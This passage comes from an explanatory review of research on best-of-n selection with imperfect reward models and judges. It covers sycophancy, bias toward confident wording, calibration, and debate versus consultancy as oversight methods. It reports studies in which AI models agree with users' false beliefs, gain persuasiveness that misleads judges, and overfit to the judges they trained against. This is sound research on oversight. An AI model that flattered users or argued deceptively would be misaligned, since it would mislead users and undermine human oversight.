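| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 |
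| Insert a false assumption into the reasoning | −0.78 |
| Change the numbers in the question but not in the solution | −0.85 |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that such models detect fluency more than logic. These figures only partly support that conclusion, since two kinds of logical fault lowered the scores heavily and wording barely affected them. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) argues that step length and stock phrases can raise scores regardless of correctness, but that effect was small for this scorer.

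Even a slight bias can matter if it recurs at every step. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a generator writes strings of letters and the scorer overrates every string that ends in "a". If "a" and "b" should be equally common and the scorer overrates "a" by 10%, sampling in proportion to the scores picks "a" 52.4% of the time. The bias is hard to notice in one letter, but over 1,000 letters it adds about 24 extra "a"s, more than the standard deviation of about 16. The example shows how a bias builds up, but not that it favours falsehood, because every string is still acceptable.

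Individual searches are hard to classify. In one biology question that Dalal and colleagues traced, the perplexity-guided search chose a wrong path over the correct one by 0.009, which is close to a tie on scores near −3. They also examined 25 cases in which a single draw was right and the wider search was wrong, and the wrong path consistently had the better score. This would tend to happen even if the scores were pure noise, because the search selects for high scores, so it doesn't show that the surviving errors were unusually convincing.

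## Do scorers reward agreement and confidence at the expense of truth?

Most reward models for chat learn from people's choices between answers, and people do not choose on truth alone. These models usually rate a true answer above a false one. On a sizeable minority of questions, however, they rate a false answer higher when it agrees with the user, and they often give lower scores to correct answers that express doubt. Choosing the highest-scoring answer can therefore make answers more truthful on average but less truthful on some questions.

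Researchers call the tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy.

### An early test with Claude's reward model

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five AI assistants and found sycophancy in all of them. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when users challenged its answers.

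To find out whether the scorer contributed, the team took the reward model used to train Claude 2 and applied best-of-n to as many as 32 replies from a version of Claude 1.3. They tracked three kinds of sycophancy:

- **Feedback:** praising an argument more when the user says they like it.
- **Answer:** changing a factual answer to match the user's suggestion.
- **Mimicry:** repeating a user's mistake, such as naming the wrong poet, without correcting it.

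Choosing the best-scoring output reduced both answer sycophancy and mimicry sycophancy. Claim (c), that the selected output is wrong more often as n grows, was therefore false for these two kinds of error.

The team then gave the same reward model a short opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful replies and the assistant agreed. Responses selected with this prompted version were consistently less sycophantic than those selected with the original. Both versions had the same weights, so some of the original's errors came from what it rewarded by default, not only from an inability to recognise the truth.

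By contrast, feedback and mimicry sycophancy both rose while Anthropic was training Claude 2 by reinforcement learning with the same reward model. The starting model and the prompts also differed, so the method alone may not explain the contrast.

### Convincing replies to 266 misconceptions

For a harder test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty. The hardest were the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. In each conversation, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model scored three replies: a short correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing reply that agreed with the user.

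The sycophantic reply outscored the short correction for 95% of the misconceptions. The correction with an explanation usually outscored the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time.

The comparison was deliberately demanding because each sycophantic reply was the one another reward model scored highest out of 4,096, and the team did not select the corrections this way. The short corrections also gave no reasons, so the 95% may reflect a preference for detail as well as for agreement.

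Five crowd-workers per pair, without internet access, also compared the sycophantic replies with the explained corrections. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The selected errors therefore persuaded some people, which bears on claim (b), that errors surviving selection are more convincing than the generator's usual ones. A full test would also need people's judgements of sycophantic replies that were not selected.

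In the last experiment, the team told the generator to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 replies per misconception and used the Claude 2 reward model to choose one. Claude 2 checked whether each reply refuted the misconception. Selection reduced sycophancy on average, but about 75% of the hardest misconceptions still got a sycophantic reply. An ideal scorer, which always picks a truthful reply if there is one, would have reduced that to about 25%.

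### How selection can help and still fall far short

For about 25% of the hardest misconceptions, the pool contained no truthful reply. For another 50%, the pool contained a truthful reply but the reward model did not select it, so it failed in about two-thirds of the cases where a truthful reply was available. These failures directly support claim (a), that the selected output is sometimes wrong and convincing, although the generator had been instructed to mislead.

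A scorer can strongly favour the truth and still usually pick a false reply, because a rare truthful reply has to beat every false one in the pool. Suppose a pool contains one truthful reply and 4,000 sycophantic ones, and the truthful reply scores higher than 99.9% of the sycophantic replies the generator can write. The chance that it beats all 4,000 is 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%. This is about 70 times the chance of picking it at random, but an ideal scorer would pick it every time.

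*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measures a similar shortfall on 512 grade-school mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each. The researchers started from a perfect verifier and degraded it in controlled ways.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single draw | 21% |
| Verifier that checks only the answer's format | 21% |
| Verifier with 30% of its verdicts flipped | 29% |
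| Most common answer | 46% |
| Verifier with 10% of its verdicts flipped | 53% |
| Perfect verifier | 77% |

Flipping one verdict in ten removed over 40% of the possible improvement, but accuracy was still more than double that of a single draw. The format check did no better than chance because it measured a real property of the answers that had little to do with correctness. A scorer that favours agreement with the user can fail in the same way when the user is wrong.

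### Agreement helps on some questions and hurts on others

Later work explains why Sharma's average results improved while the hardest cases remained bad. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how much best-of-n changes the rate of sycophancy on a given prompt:

change = n × Cov(A, uⁿ⁻¹)

Here A is 1 if a reply agrees with the user's mistake and 0 otherwise, u is the reply's score percentile, and Cov is the covariance across the generator's replies. The formula follows from the density n·uⁿ⁻¹ derived in the third section and is exact when no two replies tie. Selection increases sycophancy if agreeing replies are over-represented among the high scores, and reduces it if corrections are.

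Shapira and colleagues tested which case is more common, using factual questions where the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

They then ran best-of-n without telling the generator which side to take. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the rest, so claim (c) held for only one of the two groups. The team had sorted the prompts using a different model's replies, so the sorting did not guarantee this result.

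An average over all prompts can hide this split. Suppose that 30% of single replies are sycophantic, and that selection raises the rate to 60% on a third of prompts and lowers it to 5% on the rest. The overall rate falls from 30% to about 23%, but users who send prompts in that third get sycophantic replies twice as often.

Recent reward models still sometimes favour agreement over truth. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 ranking. They used only questions that each model got right when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured that answer 24–63% of the time, with the leading model at 31%.

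Fein and colleagues also tried to remove this bias by deleting the part of each model's internal representation most tied to agreement. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less agreement with right ones. Users are often right, so agreement is a useful sign that an answer is correct as well as a source of error.

### Where the preference for agreement comes from

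A common explanation is that people prefer flattering replies, and reward models learn this preference from their choices. Sharma and colleagues found some support for it in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowd-workers' choices. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. But truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

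Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, distinguished warranted from unwarranted agreement. An LLM judge rated how much each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The study covered HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena user votes, and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

The table shows how much more often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

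| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, which weakens the idea that people generally reward flattery. It also varied by dataset. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters strongly preferred agreement, while Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred disagreement.

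Who judges the replies may explain part of this difference. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because someone who holds a mistaken belief may prefer a reply that shares it. Chatbot Arena users judge replies to their own prompts. But the three datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of who judges.

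Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train reward models on these datasets, so they did not measure how much of the preference a scorer would learn. They point out that when a dataset contains many valid claims, a preference for agreement could be justified there and still teach a model to associate agreement with quality in general. That would fit the difficulty Fein and colleagues had in separating agreement from quality.

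An LLM judge can pick up the same preference from its grading instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to produce this effect, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write instructions for grading replies on each. Although the request did not mention sycophancy, the instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided correcting users, even when the users had the facts wrong.

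The team then trained a small Llama model using judges that followed these instructions. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values and 37.9% when they were neutral. The effect was small, and values picked at random shifted behaviour in both directions. The experiment used reinforcement learning, but a judge with the same instructions would also favour agreeable replies in best-of-n.

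The candidates can also become more agreeable. Across 14 models, placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The scorer would then choose from a pool with more sycophantic replies.

### Confident wording

Reward models also tend to favour answers that sound confident. When Fein and colleagues added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy in picking them over incorrect ones fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged, although the hedged version was more honest.

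In best-of-n, this bias probably matters most on hard questions. If a generator hedges when it is unsure, nearly all its correct answers to a hard question may contain hedges, so a confident wrong answer can score highest. This is less likely if it hedges at random, because a large pool will usually contain a correct answer without a hedge.

The reward models were also poor at matching confidence to correctness. Fein and colleagues labelled each answer as low, medium or high confidence and checked whether the models preferred higher confidence labels when they had the right answer. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model and close to zero for the worst.

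### Can selection make stated confidence less reliable?

A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove that best-of-n can worsen calibration even with what they call a noiseless verifier. This verifier ranks answers by stated confidence rather than correctness, which limits what the result shows.

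The proposition concerns a system that accepts an answer only if its stated confidence, r, reaches a threshold, and a question on which the true chance of success, p, is below that threshold. Every accepted answer is therefore overconfident, with a calibration error of (r − p)².

Lovén and colleagues prove that if the scorer never rates a less confident accepted answer above a more confident one, the expected error of an accepted answer is at least as large after best-of-n as in a single draw. If the scorer ranks all answers strictly by confidence, the error keeps growing with n until the selected answer has the highest confidence the generator ever states.

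For example, suppose a generator answers a question correctly 60% of the time. Each answer comes with a stated confidence of 70%, 80% or 90%, all equally likely whether or not the answer is correct. The system accepts any answer with a stated confidence of at least 70%, so it accepts every answer.

| How the answer is chosen | Average stated confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 80% | 60% |
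| Most confident of 4 | 88% | 60% |
| Most confident of 16 | 90% | 60% |
| A correct one of 4, if there is one | 80% | 97% |

Choosing by confidence increases overconfidence from 20 to 30 percentage points without improving the answers. With a scorer that recognises correct answers (last row), the selected answer is right more often than its stated confidence implies, because the generator's confidence does not account for the selection.

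The proposition also holds p fixed, which assumes that confidence carries no information about which candidates are correct. Suppose instead that half of the correct answers state 90% confidence and a sixth state 70%, and that these shares are reversed for wrong answers. The most confident of 16 answers is then right about 82% of the time, and overconfidence falls from 21 points in a single draw to 8. The error formula would nevertheless show calibration getting worse, because it still compares confidence with 60%.

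The condition on the scorer is also strict. Fein's results show that reward models tend to favour confident wording, but the proposition requires that they never rank a less confident accepted answer above a more confident one. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that a tendency is not enough, because calibration could still improve at large n.

Their experiment shows that the result depends on what the scorer rewards. They sampled up to 32 answers from Qwen-2.5-7B on each of 100 tasks in mathematics, factual knowledge and code. The model's stated confidence was nearly always 100%, so they measured confidence by the average probability it assigned to its words. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

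The selector had access to the correct answers. When it only minimised this error, best-of-32 cut the Brier score from about 0.55 to 0.27. When it also gave a large bonus for clearing the threshold, the score was about 0.39. The bonus made calibration worse, but the selected answers were still better calibrated than single draws. A real scorer has no answer key, so it would probably do worse.

Selection can also undermine a verifier's estimate of its reliability. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) studies verifiers that accept an answer only if its score passes a threshold, set to limit errors among accepted answers. When the threshold was based on ordinary answers, the error rate among accepted answers rose as n increased to 32. Few runs exceeded the error limit, mainly because most accepted no answers. Basing the threshold on selected answers restored the guarantee, but at n = 32 the verifiers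 then accepted at most 0.5% of answers in three of the four main set-ups.

### Familiar style and polished writing

Scorers can also favour answers that resemble the output of related language models. Fein and colleagues report that Malik's team found reward models rank answers from their own family of language models slightly higher on average. Fein and colleagues looked for a broader effect by measuring how much more probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model than under others. The correlation between this measure of style and the reward models' scores averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative.

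Some of that correlation may reflect real differences in quality, since a better model also has a recognisable style. In ordinary best-of-n, all the candidates come from one generator, so a preference for that generator's style has little effect on which one is chosen. That preference matters more when a system pools answers from several models, because a wrong answer in a familiar style could then beat a correct one in an unfamiliar style.

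Longer, more elaborate answers do not always score higher either. On grade-school mathematics, the oldest of the five reward models scored long-winded correct answers above short ones. Several newer models scored the short ones higher, and sometimes rated even a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had tried to remove the preference for length and appear to have overcorrected.

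Length bias probably caused few wrong selections in mathematics. When Fein and colleagues largely removed the link between length and score, the average accuracy of the best-scoring of 64 answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

LLM judges have a related weakness. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 14 LLM judges in *Can You Trick the Grader?* and found that all of them gave inflated scores to some wrong mathematics solutions that were phrased persuasively. In best-of-n, such phrasing would favour falsehood only if it appeared more often, or raised scores more, in wrong answers than in correct ones.

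## Does selecting the most persuasive arguments mislead a judge?

Selecting the most persuasive arguments can mislead a judge who hears only one side. When a single expert argues for an answer, choosing its most persuasive arguments makes the judge more likely to accept that answer, whether it is right or wrong. In the best-known experiment, this lowered the judge's accuracy. When two experts argued for opposing answers, more persuasive arguments were associated with higher accuracy, but later studies found a smaller effect or none.

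Researchers call the one-sided arrangement consultancy and the two-sided one debate. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Their proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

### How the main experiment selected arguments

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset, about science fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each question came with the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The experts were language models that could read the story. The judge, either a language model or a person, could not and had to rely on what the experts wrote.

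Experts could quote the story, and a program marked quotations that exactly matched the text as verified. The LLM judges were told to trust only those. Each debate or consultancy lasted three rounds. Debaters wrote at the same time and could answer points from earlier rounds, while a consultant answered the judge's questions. The team capped transcripts at 900 words because LLM judges tended to favour longer arguments.

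Selection took place in every round:

1. The expert wrote n arguments for the answer that the researchers had assigned to it.
2. The program checked the quotations.
3. GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, read each argument and gave the probability that the expert's answer was correct. In debates, it read the argument beside a stock reply in which the opponent merely asserted that its own answer was better.
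4. The argument with the highest probability went into the transcript.

In one example from the paper, two arguments for the same answer received probabilities of 99.98% and 95.4%, so the procedure would have selected the first. The procedure did not use the correct answer. GPT-4-Turbo was also the main LLM judge, so the arguments were tailored to the judge's preferences.

Larger n did make debaters more persuasive. In the matches below, each pair of debaters argued both sides of every question, and GPT-4-Turbo judged.

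| Model | Candidates per argument | Win rate of the debater with more candidates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2 against 1 | 58% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4 against 1 | 62% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16 against 1 | 77% |
| Claude 2.1 | 4 against 1 | 60% |
| Claude 2.1 | 16 against 4 | 56% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 against 4 | 53% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 32 against 16 | 50% |

GPT-4-Turbo gained nothing from going beyond 16 candidates. Khan and colleagues sampled more randomly when generating 32, and they suspect this made the arguments too varied.

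### What happened to accuracy

With experts choosing from 16 candidates, judges gave the correct answer this often:

| Help for the judge | LLM judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

An LLM judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. Debate therefore closed much of the gap to that accuracy, while consultancy closed little of it.

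The team also varied how persuasive the experts were, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. In consultancy, the judge's accuracy fell as n grew, because selection helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. In debate, accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive.

The debate trend came from 20 debaters that differed in their underlying model as well as in n, and the model had the greatest influence on persuasiveness. A better model may both argue more persuasively and find better evidence, so the trend is weaker evidence about selection alone than it appears. Among best-of-n debaters alone, accuracy still rose with skill. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) calls the relationship between skill and accuracy ambiguous among the strongest debaters.

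The human study provides less evidence about selection because its main test used n = 16 throughout. In earlier trials with GPT-4 debaters, human accuracy in debates without judge questions ranged from 86% to 92%, and one of those trials used no selection. Accuracy was lower with two weaker debaters, but that comparison again changed the model. People were about equally accurate with both weaker debaters, although LLM judges had found one far more persuasive than the other, so what persuades a model may not reliably predict what persuades a person.

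### Why consultancy gets worse

Let c be how often the judge agrees with a correct consultant, and w how often it agrees with a wrong one. Khan and colleagues gave equal weight to the two cases, so:

accuracy = ½c + ½(1 − w) = ½ + (c − w)/2

Accuracy falls whenever selection raises w by more than it raises c.

Khan and colleagues suggest that this happens because training on human feedback makes chat models good at arguing for correct answers and poor at arguing for wrong ones. Selection then has more room to improve the wrong arguments and may turn up deceptive approaches that the model would otherwise rarely use.

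But accuracy can also fall when selection helps both sides equally. In the invented example below, selection multiplies the odds that the judge agrees with a consultant by the same factor, whether the consultant is right or wrong.

| Odds multiplied by | Judge agrees with a correct consultant | Judge agrees with a wrong consultant | Overall agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 35% | 65% |
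| 2 | 67% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 80% | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 16 | 94% | 80% | 87% | 57% |
| 64 | 98% | 94% | 96% | 52% |

Once the judge accepts nearly every correct argument, its acceptance rate can rise much only for wrong ones. Half the arguments defend wrong answers, so a judge that always agrees is right half the time. Arnesen and colleagues note that Khan's LLM judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. At 90% agreement, accuracy cannot exceed 60%, even if the judge accepts every correct argument. The judge's tendency to agree could therefore explain much of the decline in accuracy, whether or not selection uncovered deceptive arguments.

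Selection may also help consultants who are assigned a wrong answer, because it discards their failed attempts. Khan and colleagues report that models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. If a model conceded in a fifth of its attempts, for example, all four of its candidates would be concessions less than 0.2% of the time. The team's ratings of debaters' arguments fit this account, since scores varied more among arguments for wrong answers than among those for right ones, and selection discarded the weak arguments.

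All these explanations support a version of claim (b), that the errors that survive selection are more convincing than the generator's usual errors. But the evidence is partly circular, because GPT-4-Turbo both selected the arguments and judged the results.

### Why debate can get better

Debate is different because the judge must reject one of the two sides. If the odds favour the correct side by 3 to 1, doubling the strength of both sides leaves accuracy at 75%. Accuracy rises only if the correct side gains more. The increase in accuracy that Khan and colleagues found is therefore evidence that truth had an advantage on these questions.

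The evidence that rebuttal produces that advantage is weak. In the first round, neither debater has seen the other's argument, and the selection step uses only the stock reply. LLM judges were nevertheless most accurate after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell substantially when debates went past two.

A better explanation is that debaters that used selection tended to include more verified quotations. A story usually contains lines that support the correct answer or contradict the wrong one, so the debater defending the correct answer has better quotations to choose from.

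The mistakes of the human judges fit this explanation. Khan and colleagues examined all 161 of them and found different main causes in the two protocols:

- In 67% of the debates that misled the judge, the correct debater had chosen its quotations poorly.
- In 74% of the consultancies that did so, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a wrong consultant.

Selection can correct the first problem by finding better quotations for the correct debater. It will probably worsen the second, because an argument that omits damaging evidence is usually more persuasive. The judge then cannot tell whether the consultant is hiding such evidence or whether there is none.

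In another test, the team selected arguments with a different model, GPT-4-Base, and kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was less accurate than when its own preferences guided the selection, and its accuracy rose less clearly with the debaters' skill. Selecting by the judge's own preferences therefore seems to have helped it reach the right answer in these debates, perhaps because GPT-4-Turbo favoured verified evidence. In ordinary best-of-n, the same method would be an effective way to find errors the judge misses.

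### The experiment never chose between true and false answers

In ordinary best-of-n, the candidates can include both correct and incorrect answers. In Khan's experiment, every candidate in a set argued for the same assigned answer, so the scores only determined which argument for that answer was used.

A persuasive falsehood by definition beats a correct answer in the same set of candidates, but a wrong consultant's candidates included no correct answers. The experiment is therefore evidence about how convincing errors become, but not about claim (c), that the selected output is wrong more often as n grows.

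Assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time also makes consultancy look worse than it would in ordinary use. Under this rule, a judge that always accepts the consultant's answer is right 50% of the time. If the consultant instead defends its own answer and is right 88% of the time, so is the judge.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this more realistic arrangement, which they call open consultancy, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Their expert, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the correct answer on 88% of questions about a text that the judge could not read. LLM judges were about as convinced when the expert chose the wrong answer as when it chose the correct one.

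In the corresponding form of debate, a second copy argued against the expert's choice. Judges caught many more of the expert's errors but also rejected more of its correct answers. On the questions about hidden texts, they were less accurate overall than in open consultancy.

An opponent can thus help the judge reject falsehoods while lowering its overall accuracy. When the expert is right 88% of the time, correct answers outnumber wrong ones by more than 7 to 1. If the judge's rejection rate for correct answers rises by one percentage point, its rejection rate for wrong answers must therefore rise by more than 7 points to keep overall accuracy the same. An opponent is more useful when accepting a wrong answer does more harm or when the expert is less reliable.

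### How much depends on verified quotations

Khan and colleagues tested the role of quotations by removing parts of the experts' arguments. In both protocols, judges did worse when experts could argue but not use the quotation system, because the wrong side could lie more easily. Judges did much better when experts could present only quotations. Free-form argument therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one.

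Verifying a quote shows that it appears in the story, not that it means what the debater claims. One debate in Arnesen's study was about why a family was travelling. One debater argued that the family wanted to colonise planets, and quoted a plan to have many children. The other argued that the family wanted money, and quoted the grandfather's remark about a hundred million dollars. A judge who cannot read the story has to guess which passage matters more.

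The judge also has to use the verification marks. Under Khan's first instructions, the LLM judge gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones. More explicit instructions corrected this, so the judge's accuracy fell when the researchers marked the correct debater's quotations as unverified.

Debate helped less when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Khan and colleagues tried it on ten benchmarks with GPT-4 in every role, and it did worse than simpler methods on all but TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Debate between GPT-4 models also didn't help Claude 2 on general knowledge questions. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct.

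### A wider range of questions

Kenton and colleagues compared the protocols on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Three were extractive tasks, in which the experts could read a text that the judge could not. Five were closed tasks, in which everyone had the same information, on subjects including mathematics, logic and science. The ninth used questions with images.

Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the researchers assigned the answers to argue for. Its advantage over letting the judge answer alone was much less consistent. On extractive tasks, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. On closed tasks, it helped GPT-3.5, made no statistically significant difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate.

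The team also tested selection directly by comparing debaters that chose from four arguments with debaters that wrote only one. Selection made the debaters more persuasive but did not substantially change the judge's accuracy. Unlike Khan's experiment, this one stopped at n = 4, and the debating model compared its own arguments directly instead of rating each one against a stock reply.

Correct debaters generally had a persuasive advantage in these tests, especially on closed tasks. But greater persuasiveness helps the judge reach the correct answer only if it increases that advantage. On extractive tasks, the advantage grew slightly as debaters became more persuasive, and accuracy rose with it, but there was no clear trend on closed tasks.

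Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge relies less on the debaters when it can examine the question directly. That would explain why persuasive skill had little effect on closed tasks. Relying less on the debaters also limits the harm a persuasive but wrong one can do there.

### Training models to persuade

Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win instead of selecting among their arguments. They sampled pairs of speeches for the same side from a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, then trained it to favour the speech that made the judge more confident in that side. One model learned from debates and another from consultancies, both on QuALITY stories that the judge could not read.

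Training made both models more persuasive. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy in debates rose by 4 percentage points. The judge's agreement with the consultant rose from 36% to about 50%, but its accuracy when judging the consultant did not change.

This result helps to test why accuracy fell in Khan's consultancies. By the formula above, accuracy stays unchanged when right and wrong consultants gain equally. Arnesen and colleagues had trained their judge to be less agreeable, because ordinary GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time. The trained judge agreed at most 50% of the time, so correct consultants still had room to gain, and greater persuasiveness did not measurably reduce accuracy. The study also used a different model from Khan's, and training instead of selection, so the change of judge may not fully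 explain why the results differed.

The two models learned different ways to persuade:

| Measure | Trained debater | Trained consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Change in number of quoted words | +96% | −70% (barely significant) |
| Correlation between success with the training judge and with GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The consultant also became repetitive: by the end of training, 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The lower correlation suggests that some of what the consultant learned worked only on the judge it had trained against. Wrong arguments that one judge finds more convincing may therefore not convince another, so consultancy experiments give weaker support to claim (b).

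To find out what the opponent contributed, the team compared four ways of presenting arguments, averaging over different stages of training.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A case for one answer | 68% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| A case for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the benefit came from having a case for each answer. Direct replies could account for at most the final 2 points, and that difference may instead come from how the debaters trained. Single-round debates, which have no replies, were as accurate as two-round debates. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that having an opponent during training may matter more, because it makes empty repetition less successful.

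### Experts that can change their answers

In debate, an expert must defend its answer even after hearing a better argument. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, instead let experts change their minds. Two models that disagreed on a question exchanged reasons for up to five turns, each time keeping their own answer or adopting the other's. A weaker model then made the final decision.

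The study used difficult questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam on which exactly one of the two experts was right. All the judges saw the full question but were much weaker than the experts.

| Help for the judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate cases for both answers | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Guessing between the experts' answers would have been right 50% of the time, so these judges gained little from the debates. They did better on average when the experts made their cases without replying to each other. The debaters wrote one argument at a time without selection, so these figures do not show whether more persuasive debaters would have helped or hurt.

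Jiang and colleagues tested persuasive selection within disagreement resolution on 126 GPQA questions. One expert, GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, wrote up to four messages per turn. The other expert picked the message that moved it most towards the writer's answer, and was told not to check the facts.

| Candidate messages | Accuracy when GPT-4o's messages were selected | Accuracy when Claude's messages were selected |
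|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| 2 | 71.4% | 69.0% |
| 4 | 70.6% | 66.7% |

The largest change from the first row is five questions, which could easily be chance. The test therefore showed no clear effect in either direction, though it was too small to rule out a modest one.

In this protocol, a persuasive falsehood had to convince the other expert rather than the judge. The experts almost always reached agreement, and the judge accepted their shared answer at least 99% of the time, which offered almost no protection when that answer was false.

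The experts differed widely in how often they switched answers when they had the chance. The next table shows each expert's rate, calculated from the frequencies that Jiang and colleagues report.

| Expert | Gave up a correct answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o abandoned its answer almost equally often whether it was right or wrong. Kimi K2 Thinking was much more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a correct one. This helps explain why disagreement resolution beat debate by 21.3 points with GLM and Kimi but by only 4.3 with GPT-4o and Claude. Letting experts change their minds favours truth only if true arguments persuade them more often than false ones do.

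### When an opponent helps the truth

Pressure to persuade favours the truth when an opponent can point to evidence that the judge can and will check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested this condition on code and logic problems, where a program could determine the correct answer. One model proposed an answer and another criticised it. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated its criticisms as claims to verify.

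In the other two pairings, debate had no effect. When a critic joined the discussion, the judge's rate of checking claims fell by tens of percentage points. A critic can therefore give a judge something to check while also making it less likely to check for itself.

In that study, a single independent critique provided most of the benefit, and further replies made no measurable difference. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that replies did help when debate supplied the signal for training a model. With a deliberately weakened judge, verdicts stayed more reliable when a critic responded to the first speaker, and even more so when the first speaker could reply. With that extra reply, final accuracy was nearly as high as with the stronger judge. Replies may therefore matter more when the judge cannot solve the problem itself, or when the debaters adapt to the judge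 over many rounds of training.

People may use debates better than some models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate improved people's accuracy, while consultancy left it about the same (51.25% before, 48.75% after). Results for LLM judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the drop was not statistically significant.

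A persuasive consultant can also affect how confident people are. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Consultancy tended to make them more confident whether or not they were right. Debate made their judgments more accurate and their confidence better calibrated. People who already held mainstream views benefited most.

Even with a good opponent, a debate may favour what the models believe over what is true. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models persuaded best when they defended positions they already held, although arguing the other side could lead them to write more elaborate, higher-quality arguments. This advantage helps the truth when the model's belief is correct. But if two copies of a model share a mistaken belief, the copy defending the correct answer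 has to argue against that belief, so the copy defending the false answer may be more persuasive.

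## What happens to accuracy when replies are chosen to change people's minds?

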